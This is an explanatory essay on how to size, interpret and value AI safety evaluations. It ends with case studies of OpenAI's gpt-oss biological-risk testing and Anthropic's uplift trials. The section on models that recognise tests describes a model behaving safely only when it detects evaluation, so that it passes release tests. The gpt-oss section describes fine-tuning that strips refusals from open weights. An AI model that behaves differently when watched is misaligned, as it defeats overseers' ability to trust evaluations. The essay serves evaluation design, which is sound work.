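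The committee can also save money by using a *one-sided* test, because only the upper end of the interval matters for a release decision. This test needs about 21% fewer people for the same 5% error limit and 80% chance of detecting the effect. IDinsight adds that decision-makers can sometimes accept an error limit above the conventional 5%, though a committee worried about a catastrophe may need a stricter one. The paper also recommends considering Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with what people believed beforehand and gives results such as a 60% probability that one option is better. A committee that knows its loss ratio can act directly on that probability.

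### What a clean result establishes

Many safety tests end without a single harmful output. If each of *n* independent trials has a probability *p* of producing one, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 520 trials, this chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.57%, and smaller when *p* is higher. Evaluators who see no harmful outputs in 520 trials can therefore report with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.57%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same upper limit.

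Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses this example because 520 is the size of AdvBench, a popular collection of harmful requests. The paper is a July 2026 preprint from a security firm, APIsec Research Labs, and its mathematics is mostly decades old, as Kaur acknowledges. Its sample sizes are correct. To keep the chance of a false pass below 5%, a test that allows no harmful outputs needs:

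- 299 trials if the unacceptable rate is 1%
- 2,995 trials if it is 0.1%
- 29,956 trials if it is 0.01%

Comparing two models takes many more prompts than setting an upper limit on one model's harm rate. Kaur calculates that evaluators would need about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. A committee that only needs to know whether the new model's harm rate is below 1% shouldn't run the larger test of whether it is better than the old one.

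The 299 trials limit false passes but not false alarms. The chat model's committee would accept a filter that lets through 0.2% of attempts, yet such a filter has a 45% chance of letting at least one through in 299 trials and so failing the test. The committee can reduce false alarms by running more trials and allowing a few successful attempts.

| Successful attempts allowed | Attempts needed for a 5% false-pass limit at 1% | Chance of a false alarm at 0.2% |
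|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 45% |
| 1 | 473 | 24% |
| 2 | 628 | 13% |

Only the plan with 628 attempts meets the 20% limit on false alarms. It allows two harmful answers, but a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time is no more likely to pass than under the plan that allows none.

### How strong does the evidence have to be?

The 5% limit on false passes is still a convention. A committee can replace it with a figure based on its loss ratio *L* and its *prior odds*, the probability before the test that the model is unsafe divided by the probability that it is safe.

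Let Λ be the probability of the test result if the model is unsafe, divided by its probability if the model is safe. Multiplying the prior odds by Λ gives the odds after the test. The committee should release the model when those odds, multiplied by *L*, are below 1. Rearranging gives the required strength of evidence:

Λ < 1/(*L* × prior odds)

With an *L* of 100 and a 10% prior probability of danger, the prior odds of danger are 1 to 9, so Λ has to be below 0.09. This is the same factor of 11 in favour of safety as before. If the committee began with even odds, it would need a factor of 100.

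The 628-attempt plan doesn't quite meet the first of these standards. If the unsafe rate is 1% and the safe rate is 0.2%, no successes in 628 attempts would be 157 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. Exactly one success would be 31 times as likely, and exactly two only 6 times, so a committee that needs a factor of 11 should not release the model after two. With 702 attempts, two successes would reach that factor. The chance of a false pass at 1% would then fall to about 3%, and the chance of a false alarm at 0.2% would be 17%.

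Kaur's own examples treat half the unsafe rate as safe. From even odds and with an *L* of 100, a clean result would need 915 trials when the unsafe rate is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%. These figures are also correct, but they would make a poor release rule. A clean result would be very convincing, but a model at 0.5%, which counts as safe when the unsafe rate is 1%, has only about a 1% chance of producing no harmful outputs in 915 trials. A committee setting a release rule should either allow some harmful outputs or leave a wider gap between the safe and unsafe rates.

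For very rare harms, no practical number of trials is enough. On these assumptions, if evaluators can run at most 100,000 trials and the unsafe rate is below about 1 in 72,000, even a perfect result can't halve the odds that the model is unsafe. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger is this rare. Where one might be, the safety case needs other kinds of evidence, such as a test of whether staff would notice an attack in progress.

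### Related prompts count for less

These calculations assume the trials are independent, but evaluators often write one prompt and then reword it several times. If the model refuses the original, it will probably refuse the variations too, so each adds less information than a new prompt would.

Statisticians estimate the loss with the *design effect*, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results in the same family. With ten prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 702 attempts would be worth about 369 independent ones. With families of 25 and the same correlation, they would be worth about 206. For Kaur's 520 prompts in families of ten, the upper limit on the harm rate would rise from 0.57% to roughly 1.1%. Kaur warns that this shortcut is approximate and recommends a model that includes the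 correlation directly.

Repeated answers to the same prompt cause a similar problem. In an example Kaur discusses, Anthropic gave Claude 2, one of its early models, 328 prompts and sampled five answers to each. The model card reported that four prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. This puts the share of vulnerable prompts between 0.33% and 3.09%, with 95% confidence. Readers can't work out the share of harmful *answers* among the 1,640, though that would better measure what users receive.

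In a more extreme case, an expert adapts each question to the previous answer. A hundred such questions count as one attempt because they all depend on the same person and line of attack. For a second independent trial, evaluators have to start again with another expert who hasn't seen the results.

### Why a discriminating test beats a larger one

A test is more informative when safe and unsafe models get more different results. This difference matters more than the number of trials. The table gives Kaur's illustrative rates and the strength of each clean result as a factor.

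| Test | Chance of finding harm in an unsafe model | Chance of finding it in a safe model | A clean result favours safety by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 fixed prompts | 0.1% per prompt | 0.05% per prompt | 1.3 |
| One expert campaign | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| Five campaigns by a less discriminating method | 90% each | 85% each | 7.6 |

A single campaign by the discriminating method is worth slightly more than five by the other, and about as much as 4,400 of the fixed prompts. (One of Kaur's captions claims a difference of "two orders of magnitude" between the two kinds of campaign. On the paper's own measure of evidence, each discriminating campaign is worth about five times as much as one of the others.)

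Both methods have a 90% success rate against unsafe models, so you can't tell them apart by that rate alone. The less discriminating method might raise an alarm about almost any model, perhaps because its graders count vague textbook chemistry as harmful. Evaluators therefore also need to know how each method performs on safe models.

To measure the 90%, testers need a *positive control*, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. If they can't find the capability in that model, failing to find it in the new model is weak evidence that the new model lacks it. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability.

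A few runs on the reference model are not enough to estimate the testers' success rate precisely. If testers find the capability in nine campaigns out of ten, the 95% interval for their true success rate is about 55% to nearly 100%. With the same 10% chance of a false alarm, a campaign that finds nothing is nine times as likely for a model without the capability as for one with it if the true success rate is 90%, but only twice as likely if the rate is 55%. Evaluators also need to choose a reference model that resembles the new one, since a method that works on an older model might fail on its successor.

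### What more trials cannot repair

**Weak elicitation.** In an early test called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of memory flaws in software. Researchers on another project then gave the same model better tools and a better way of organising its work, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*). Running the original test on ten times as many flaws would have made the 5% estimate more precise but would not have shown what the model could do with better tools.

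Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can show that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one. This is logically correct, but to assess misuse, a committee only needs to know what attackers could get the model to do. Testers can have advantages over attackers, such as access to a version of the model that never refuses or permission to retrain it. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle, but add that testers may not outperform a government's experts and that they lose their advantages if someone steals the weights.

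**Conditions unlike deployment.** A clean result applies only to the kinds of attempt that evaluators made. Suppose the chat model's testers all write in English, but 20% of real misusers write in languages the filter handles badly. Even if no English attempt succeeded, the overall success rate could be as high as 20%, and more English attempts would not reveal this.

Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This isn't necessarily a defect, because the benchmarks are meant to imitate attackers and most real users are not attackers. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with, and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

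**Models that recognise tests.** Suppose the chat model recognises 90% of the testers' attempts as tests and gives no harmful answers in those cases. In the other 10%, and in all real use, it gives usable harmful answers 3% of the time. Its rate in the test would be 0.3%, so it would pass the 702-attempt plan about 65% of the time, even though its rate in real use is three times the limit. A larger test with the same 1% limit would be more likely to pass it, because its rate in the test is below 1%.

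Recent evidence suggests that many models can recognise tests. An earlier study described in *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked nine leading models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models using tools to carry out tasks, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result is 1. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six openly available models from four families. In one family with published checkpoints, the ability was already present after the initial training on text, grew stronger when developers trained the model on example answers, and then stayed about the same.

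Evaluators can't rule out that a model recognized a test just by searching transcripts for remarks such as "this looks like a test". *EvalDetectBench* cites 2025 research in which models that do not write out their reasoning made such remarks less than 1% of the time, though their behavior did not clearly suggest they were unaware of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also found a gap between what models represent internally and what they write.

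A more direct check is to repeat the experiment after changing the model's internal activity so that the model is less likely to treat the situation as a test. According to *EvalDetectBench*, Anthropic has shown that such an intervention can change behaviour relevant to safety. If the chat model then gives more harmful answers, the committee should not rely on the original result. If nothing changes, the original result is somewhat more credible, although the intervention may not have worked fully. Evaluators can also make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real use.

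If a model recognizes the test, the trials may also not be independent. A model that adopts one strategy whenever it detects a test may give the same kind of answer on all 702 attempts. The correlation between attempts would then be close to 1, and the design effect would reduce the effective sample size to little more than one.

### What to register before the test

*Preregistration* means recording the plan before collecting the results, usually with a date and in a place outsiders can check. IDinsight recommends it for decision-focused studies because it lets evaluators depart from the usual statistical conventions without appearing to have chosen a convenient method afterwards. The chat model's evaluators could register the following.

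| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | The release committee will release the model or delay it for a month |
| One trial | One conversation by a tester who has not seen the other attempts |
| Harmful answer | Two biologists agree that it gives usable help, without knowing which model wrote it |
| Decision rule | Release if no more than two of 702 attempts succeed |
| Reasons for the rule | Unsafe rate of 1%, safe rate of 0.2%, loss ratio of 100, prior probability of danger of 10% |
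| Elicitation | The time, tools and training that testers receive |
| Positive control | Testers must beat a filter with a known weakness in at least 18 of 20 campaigns |
| Recognition check | The success rate must stay within the limit after an intervention that makes the model less likely to treat the situation as a test |

Evaluators should test prompts and grading instructions in a pilot study, then use new prompts for the 702 attempts. They can stop after the third success, because the rule already requires a delay at that point. If the first 300 attempts produce no successes, they still have to continue, because the calculations assume they will complete all 702.

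Kaur proposes a longer template that also covers the number of answers per prompt, the correlation between related prompts and the upper limit on the harm rate. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of harmful results and trials. Developers could publish those numbers with almost no effort, though they may have good reason to keep some prompts and methods private.

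The plan also needs to specify what happens if the test itself fails. For example, testers might miss the known weakness in the control filter and then find nothing wrong with the real one. The committee should agree beforehand to treat this as no result and delay the release until the evaluators have repaired the test. Otherwise, members who want to release the model could count the absence of harmful answers as a pass.

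## When is the experiment worth running?

Even a well-designed test may not be worth running. The chat model's test needs 702 attempts by skilled testers, two biologists to grade them, and time during which nobody can use the model. Before starting the test, the release committee should estimate how much the result would improve its decision.

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer explained how to judge whether a study is worth running in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). They compared the expected outcome of choosing now with the expected outcome of choosing after the study, averaged over its possible results. In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard added that probabilities alone can't show how much an uncertainty matters to someone, because that also depends on the consequences of the choice.

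### Three measures of value

Let θ be what the committee doesn't know, and let ℓ(*a*, θ) be the loss from choosing option *a* when the truth is θ. Without a study, the committee picks the option with the lowest expected loss, *B* = minₐ E[ℓ(*a*, θ)], where E is an average weighted by probability.

| Measure | What the committee learns before it chooses | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of perfect information (EVPI) | The whole truth, θ | *B* − E[minₐ ℓ(*a*, θ)] |
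| Expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) | The exact value of one uncertain quantity, *x* | *B* − E[minₐ E(ℓ(*a*, θ) given *x*)] |
| Expected value of sample information (EVSI) | The results of one particular study, *d* | *B* − E[minₐ E(ℓ(*a*, θ) given *d*)] |

None of these can be negative, because the committee is free to ignore what it learns. EVSI also can't exceed EVPI, so EVPI is a convenient first check. If a study costs more than perfect information would be worth, no improvement to its design can justify it.

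Engineers use the same measures to decide what to inspect. In *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity*, Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou (2021) consider an owner who can keep a system or upgrade it. Failure would cost 100 times as much as the upgrade, so upgrading makes sense if the chance of failure is above 1%. The owner's estimate is 0.74%, so without more information the owner keeps the system. Suppose an inspection revealed one of the system's uncertain properties and raised the estimate to 0.9%. The owner would still keep the system and would have gained nothing. If the inspection instead raised the estimate to 3%, the expected loss from failure would be three times the cost of the upgrade, so the owner would upgrade and save twice that cost.

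### A worked example

Suppose a committee thinks there is a 5% chance that its model is unsafe. A needless delay is a loss of one unit and releasing an unsafe model is a loss of 100, so, as before, the committee should release the model only if that chance is below about 1%.

Without a test, releasing the model has an expected loss of 5 (0.05 × 100) and delaying it has an expected loss of 0.95 (0.95 × 1), so the committee should delay. Perfect information would remove the remaining loss, so the EVPI is 0.95. This is much smaller than the loss of 100 from a catastrophe because delaying already avoids the catastrophe, and a test can only prevent the loss from delaying a safe model.

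Now suppose a researcher offers a test that catches 90% of unsafe models and passes 80% of safe ones.

| Result | Model is unsafe | Model is safe | Best choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 4.5% | 19% | Delay | 0.19 × 1 = 0.19 |
| Pass | 0.5% | 76% | Release | 0.005 × 100 = 0.50 |

If the model passes, the chance that it is unsafe is 0.5/76.5, or about 0.65%, so the committee can release it. The test reduces the total expected loss from 0.95 to 0.69, so it is worth 0.26.

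If the test catches only 80% of unsafe models, an unsafe model passes in 1% of all cases instead of 0.5%. The chance of danger after a pass is then 1/77, or 1.3%, which is too high for release because releasing would have an expected loss of 1.00, compared with 0.76 for delaying. The committee would therefore delay whatever the result, so the test has no value for this decision, even though a pass would cut the estimated chance of danger by almost three-quarters.

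A test that catches a share *s* of unsafe models has a value of 0.76 − 5(1 − *s*), or zero if that is negative. The value is therefore positive only if the test catches more than 84.8% of unsafe models.

| Detection rate | Value of the test |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0 |
| 84.8% | 0 |
| 90% | 0.26 |
| 95% | 0.51 |
| 100% | 0.76 |

Above the break-even rate, each extra percentage point of detection adds 0.05 to the value, compared with 0.0095 for each extra percentage point of safe models passed. The researcher should therefore work on drawing out the model's full ability before reducing false alarms, unless reducing false alarms is more than five times as easy.

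She also needs good evidence for the detection rate. Suppose her test found the dangerous capability in nine of ten campaigns against a reference model. If the committee considered every detection rate equally likely beforehand, its average estimate would now be 10/12, or 83%. Only the average matters, because the expected loss changes in proportion to the detection rate. At that average, the test is worth nothing, even though the observed rate was 90%. If the test had found the capability in 90 of 100 campaigns, the average would be 89% and the test would be worth about 0.22.

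### Learning one thing at a time

The committee may not need to find out everything. Suppose the model is unsafe only if it can help novices *and* users can get past its refusals. The committee estimates a 25% chance of the first and a 20% chance of the second, and treats them as independent, so the chance that the model is unsafe is the same 5%.

If a study could establish for certain whether the model helps novices, the committee would have a 75% chance of learning that it doesn't and releasing it without loss. Otherwise, the chance of danger would rise to 20% and the committee would delay, with an expected loss of 0.8. The overall expected loss would be 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.2, so the EVPPI is 0.75. The same calculation for the refusals gives 0.80.

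These values add up to 1.55, more than the 0.95 that perfect information is worth. They overlap because reassurance on either point is enough for the committee to release the model. If it commissions both studies at once, it would pay twice for much of the same benefit. It should consider cost in choosing which to run first, and run the other only if the first result is bad. RAND's ladder of tests saves money in a similar way.

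### Subtracting the cost of the study and the wait

The values so far are in units of one needless delay. Suppose the delay lasts four weeks and would cost $10 million if the model is safe. The test that catches 90% of unsafe models is then worth $2.6 million before costs, and running it costs $500,000.

Waiting for the result can cost much more. If the test takes a week, a safe model that passes reaches its users a week late, which is a quarter of the full delay. Since this happens in 76% of cases, the expected cost of waiting is 0.76 × 0.25 = 0.19 units, or $1.9 million, which leaves a net value of $200,000. If the test took ten days, waiting would cost about $2.7 million, and the committee should skip the test even if it were free.

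This assumes the engineers start building the filter while the test runs, so that an alarm causes no further delay. If they waited for the result, a week-long test would cost $2.4 million in delay and would no longer pay for itself. Testing an almost finished model during its last week of training could avoid most of that delay, if the model changes little in that week.

### When the value is zero

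A study has no value for a decision if no possible result would change the choice, as with the test that catches 80% of unsafe models. The same is true if the decision is made before the result arrives. If the result could still inform a later decision, such as whether to withdraw the model, the committee should value the study using the options and losses of that later decision, which are different.

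An experiment isn't worth running if nobody can act on the finding. Zhang and Esposito (2026) prove in *Reliability of AI Agents* that monitoring a deployed system costs a company money without reducing failures if the company can't make repairs or sets its repair schedule in advance.

But more capacity for repairs doesn't always make monitoring more valuable. In one of their examples, exactly one of two components has a fault that will cost the company 10 units, and repairing either component costs 1. An evaluation would show which one is faulty.

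| Repairs the company can make | Expected gain without the evaluation | Gain with it | Value of the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Two | 8 | 9 | 1 |

The evaluation is more useful when the company can make only one repair, because it would otherwise have to guess which one to make. If the company can make two, it could make both without the evaluation, so running it would only avoid an unnecessary repair.

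Zhang and Esposito also studied a real deployment, an AI agent that the recruitment firm micro1 uses to interview job candidates by video. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, about two weeks apart. During that time, the company changed the live agent's behaviour only three times. Nine of the batches fell between the first change, on 12 April, and the second, on 16 July. The estimated rate of critical failures, most of them problems synchronising audio and video, rose to 6.3% in early May before falling to 2.5% by August.

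Zhang and Esposito interpret the spring rise as a finding that had not yet led to a repair, and suggest that the company lacked repairs more than information. They acknowledge that a company that deliberately bundled its changes into a few releases would leave the same record. The failure rate also began to fall well before the July changes, so something other than a recorded repair must have contributed, perhaps an unrecorded change by the company, an update by the model's supplier, or a different mix of candidates.

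The fortnightly findings may still have been useful, because a company can also act on a finding by holding a change back. In May and June, reviewers' average rating of a test version of the agent fell from 8.5 out of 10 to 3.9, and that version's problems never reached production. If the ratings were the reason, they may have been very valuable, but no record links any change in the software to an evaluation finding. Keeping such a record would take very little work and help other companies decide how often to evaluate.

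A result can also be too old to use. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without a new evaluation, uncertainty about the agent was as large as the effect of its biggest recorded change. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of one to 21 weeks, and depends heavily on a few sudden shifts. Still, a committee that plans to decide in three months would often do better to run the test in the last few weeks before the decision than now.

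### Which questions would change experts' minds about AI risk?

The Forecasting Research Institute has estimated the value of different questions about AI. The ultimate question in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) was whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three forecasters with strong track records, and turned their answers into 75 questions about events that could happen sooner. Eight such forecasters then estimated how likely some of those events were and how each would change their view of the risk.

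The institute scores a question by how far its answer would be expected to move a person's probability. It uses a standard statistical measure of the distance between two probabilities, called Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *D* is that distance, the score is:

P(yes) × *D*(yes) + P(no) × *D*(no)

Dividing this by the score for learning the truth about extinction gives a percentage of the maximum.

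| Question | Average percentage of the maximum |
|---|---|
| Will AI cause large-scale deaths, followed by an ineffectual response? | 6.34% |
| Will AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs? | 3.55% |
| Will revenue from deep learning reach a certain level? | 1.68% |
| Will developers solve the alignment of superintelligent AI? (the best of the questions from forecasting websites) | 0.28% |

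Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high on average as popular questions from forecasting websites. There were only eight forecasters, so one person can change the ranking, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against putting much weight on individual scores. The broader finding that people's favourite questions are often uninformative seems more reliable.

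*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), an earlier project by the institute, brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in 2023. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. One of the most useful questions they found was whether METR or a similar evaluation group would find by 2030 that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Both groups said the answer would affect their views. But for a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%.

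The institute's "value of information" score measures changes in belief rather than improvements in a decision, so Howard's point about consequences applies here. Rosenberg and colleagues describe two hypothetical people for whom a question would be roughly 5% to 10% as informative as learning the truth. Suppose both would support an expensive safety measure if the chance of catastrophe were above 2%.

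| | Before | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no | Could the answer change the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried person | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% | No |
| Sceptic | 1% | 3.37% | 0.41% | Yes |

The worried person would support the measure whatever the answer, so learning it wouldn't help them decide. The sceptic's estimate would move by far fewer percentage points, but it could cross the threshold for supporting the measure.

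The institute's rankings are therefore better for finding promising subjects than for deciding which experiments to fund. Also, many of the highest-scoring questions are about disasters that nobody could or should produce in an experiment, and answers that arrive in 2030 are too late for many decisions. Someone planning a test would need to find an earlier measurement that predicts the answer, then check whether that measurement could change a particular decision.

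### Deciding which AI pilots to fund

*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, November 2026) applies value of information to companies' spending decisions about which AI products to try out. It uses the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) as a ceiling on what any experiment could be worth, then calculates the expected value of sample information (EVSI) for the particular pilot. All of the companies' figures are invented.

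| Proposed system | Cost of the pilot | EVPI | EVSI | Srivastava's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends refunds to staff | $80,000 | $157,211 | $151,051 | Fund the pilot |
| Issues refunds after a person approves each one | $140,000 | $341,766 | $335,104 | Redesign the proposal first |
| Issues refunds without approval, up to a limit | $200,000 | $88,629 | $86,105 | Don't fund the live pilot |

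The last pilot fails the simplest check because it costs more than twice what perfect information would be worth, so the company doesn't need to work out how many refunds to include.

The approval-based system has the highest EVSI, but Srivastava doesn't recommend its pilot. Under the company's risk rules, the system couldn't expand to the proposed scale even if every required safeguard worked. The EVSI of $335,104 comes from a model in which good financial results would lead to expansion. With the risk rules included, the pilot's value for that decision would have been zero. An AI developer could similarly overvalue an experiment if the law or a contract had already settled whether to release a model.

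For the system that issues refunds without approval, Srivastava recommends a $15,000 trial in which the AI makes decisions but nobody carries them out. The trial can't measure financial benefits, so its EVSI for the expansion decision is zero. It could show how often the system makes mistakes, which would help determine whether a later live pilot is safe enough to allow. This is a sensible reason to run a cheap trial, but Srivastava doesn't calculate what that information is worth, which is the hardest part of the problem for a safety team.

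In another of the paper's examples, a company runs 59 deliberate attempts at dangerous actions to estimate what share its controls would stop. Perfect information, which sets the ceiling on an experiment's value, would be worth about $1.14 million. The test is worth about $365,000, or 32% of that. The paper's software passes 279 automated tests, which is evidence that the program follows its rules, but nobody has yet tested whether the framework helps real companies choose better pilots.

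### What if the inputs are guesses?

The main objection to this approach is that nobody knows how likely a new model is to be unsafe or how much harm it would do. The value of 0.26 is less precise than it looks because the committee may have made up both the 5% chance and the harm of 100 behind it. Someone who wants to avoid a test could also choose figures that make it appear worthless.

This is a serious problem for anyone who treats the result as a measurement. But a committee that refuses to estimate anything still has to decide whether to run the test, and its assumptions will be harder to see and challenge. Committees can also often decide without exact figures.

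The table shows the value, across a range of cases, of the test that catches 90% of unsafe models and passes 80% of safe ones. The loss ratio is still 100.

| Chance that the model is unsafe | Choice without the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Release | 0 |
| 0.5% | Release | 0.25 |
| 1% | Delay | 0.69 |
| 2% | Delay | 0.58 |
| 5% | Delay | 0.26 |
| 10% | Delay | 0 |

The test is most valuable when the committee is close to undecided. It has some value whenever the chance of danger is between about 0.2% and 7.4%, so members whose estimates differ but fall within that range can still agree that the test could help.

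The loss ratio matters in the same way. Multiplying it by the odds of danger gives 5.3 in the original example (100 × 5/95), and the test has some value if this product is between 0.22 and 8. The test would still be useful even if the committee had overstated the danger by a factor of 20, but it would be worthless if the committee had understated the danger by a factor of 1.6. The committee should therefore spend its time checking for an underestimate.

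Zhang and Esposito couldn't tell how much of the interview agent's improvement came from the evaluations, because the company had no comparison group. Instead, they calculated the break-even point, which is the share of the improvement the evaluations would need to have caused to cover their cost. Reviewers cost $7,806 a month. In September, candidates filed about 428 fewer complaints than they would have if complaints had kept pace with other technical problems. If each complaint costs the company $100, the evaluations break even if they caused 18% of that reduction. If each costs $25, they need to have caused 73%.

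Managers may find that easier to judge than the evaluations' total effect. However, September was a favourable month to choose because the average reduction from June to September was much smaller, and the costs leave out the time engineers spent acting on the findings. If the typical reduction were half as large, the evaluations would have to account for 36% of it to break even at $100 per complaint.

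A committee that can fund only one test just needs to know which is worth more. Suppose a stricter alternative to the original test catches 99% of unsafe models but passes only 50% of safe ones. With a loss ratio of 100 and equal costs, the stricter test is better if the chance that the model is unsafe is above about 3.2%, and the original is better below that. Two members who estimate that chance at 4% and 8% should both choose the stricter test. If their estimates are 2% and 5%, they will have to settle the disagreement first, because the estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

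## What did biological-risk tests change?

In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and the research group Active Site each tested whether AI models could help people make biological weapons. OpenAI had to decide whether to publish a model's weights, and Anthropic had to decide how heavily to protect a new model. Active Site wasn't advising on a particular decision, so anyone using its result has to work out which decisions it applies to.

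### OpenAI's open-weight models

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. Because OpenAI could not recall the weights or stop attackers from retraining them, it tested more than the version it planned to publish.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company asked whether an attacker could retrain the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology or hacking under OpenAI's framework. It also asked whether publishing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. A model has High capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could already get, in creating known biological threats.

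In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained an open-weight model as an attacker might. They assumed the attacker knows how to train models and can spend at least a million dollars on computing, but couldn't build a similar model from scratch. Rewarding the model for answering unsafe requests cut its refusals to almost zero without lowering its general ability. The team also trained it on biology questions while letting it browse the web. In early experiments, models had fallen furthest short of experts at spotting mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the team built extra training data for that skill.

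The table compares the retrained model with human experts. An "80th percentile" score is one that only a fifth of the experts beat, and a "consensus" score comes from combining the experts' answers.

| Test | Expert level | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Above |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 63% (80th percentile) or 80% (consensus) | Between the two |
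| Errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 42% (median) or 54% (consensus) | Below both |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

The decision therefore depended heavily on how well the model could find errors in protocols. This is why METR (2025), which reviewed the experiments before the release, concentrated on ProtocolQA. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had already passed the expert level on the other three of the four biology tests. The outside reviewers recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it is an imperfect measure of real troubleshooting. OpenAI kept it and added the test on unpublished protocols.

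Wallace and colleagues also compared the retrained model with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. The retrained model scored one point higher on practical knowledge and worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model had not reached High in biology or hacking. The company writes that these findings contributed to its decision to publish.

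A different result could plausibly have changed that decision. If the retrained model had scored well above the experts on ProtocolQA, the company would have had trouble publishing the weights without setting aside its rule that a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before deployment.

Few attackers could have trained the model better than OpenAI did in 2025, but attackers have much longer to try, and someone could apply a better method to the same weights in 2028. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more data, better tools or further training on the material they had filtered out might raise the scores. The study supports claims about what a well-funded attacker could do soon after release, but OpenAI needed a safety margin for later attacks.

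### Would the release add to the danger?

To judge whether gpt-oss would advance open models, OpenAI first compared it mainly with DeepSeek's R1-0528, a leading open model at the time. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better than R1-0528. When both models could browse the web, gpt-oss led by an average of about 3 to 5 points on SecureBio's automated tests.

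Partway through the study, other companies released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI added them to its comparisons and found that they came close to the retrained gpt-oss on most tests. It concluded that publishing gpt-oss would not significantly advance open models' biological abilities.

Adding the new models was reasonable, since an attacker could download them too. The comparison was also cautious, because Wallace and colleagues had not retrained the other models, which would presumably have done better with retraining. But OpenAI published no figure for what counted as a "significant" advance. If the two new models had come out a month later, OpenAI would have seen a lead of 3 to 5 points and then had to decide whether it was significant.

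A rule based only on added risk can also miss a series of small increases, the problem Wei warned about. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk as well, and the High threshold can be used for this if it stays fixed.

Outsiders can't check where the threshold is, however. METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for calling a model High, including which expert level it would have to beat. In the practical-knowledge row of the table, the model passes or fails depending on which level is used. OpenAI first replied that it makes a holistic judgement, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology. It did not share the thresholds, its reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review. The review didn't cover whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

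The review still improved the study. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, although it had asked for ones it could carry out in 14 business days. For example, it corrected problems that had inflated scores on an earlier version of ProtocolQA and reran all the models.

### Anthropic's uplift trials

OpenAI's tests measured a model's knowledge, whereas uplift trials measure what people can do with the model's help. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers that July and listed a trial for only one, Anthropic.

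Anthropic was deciding which safeguards to give two new models, Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. It groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All its earlier models had ASL-2 safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 adds stronger security against theft of the model's weights, and separate models that check prompts and answers and block a narrow range of dangerous information. A model needs ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use biological or similar weapons.

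In the trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic had concluded from its threat analysis that the risk would stay acceptable if people with the model scored up to 2.8 times as high as the control group, and that a ratio of five or more would mean significant additional risk.

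| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70× |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53× |

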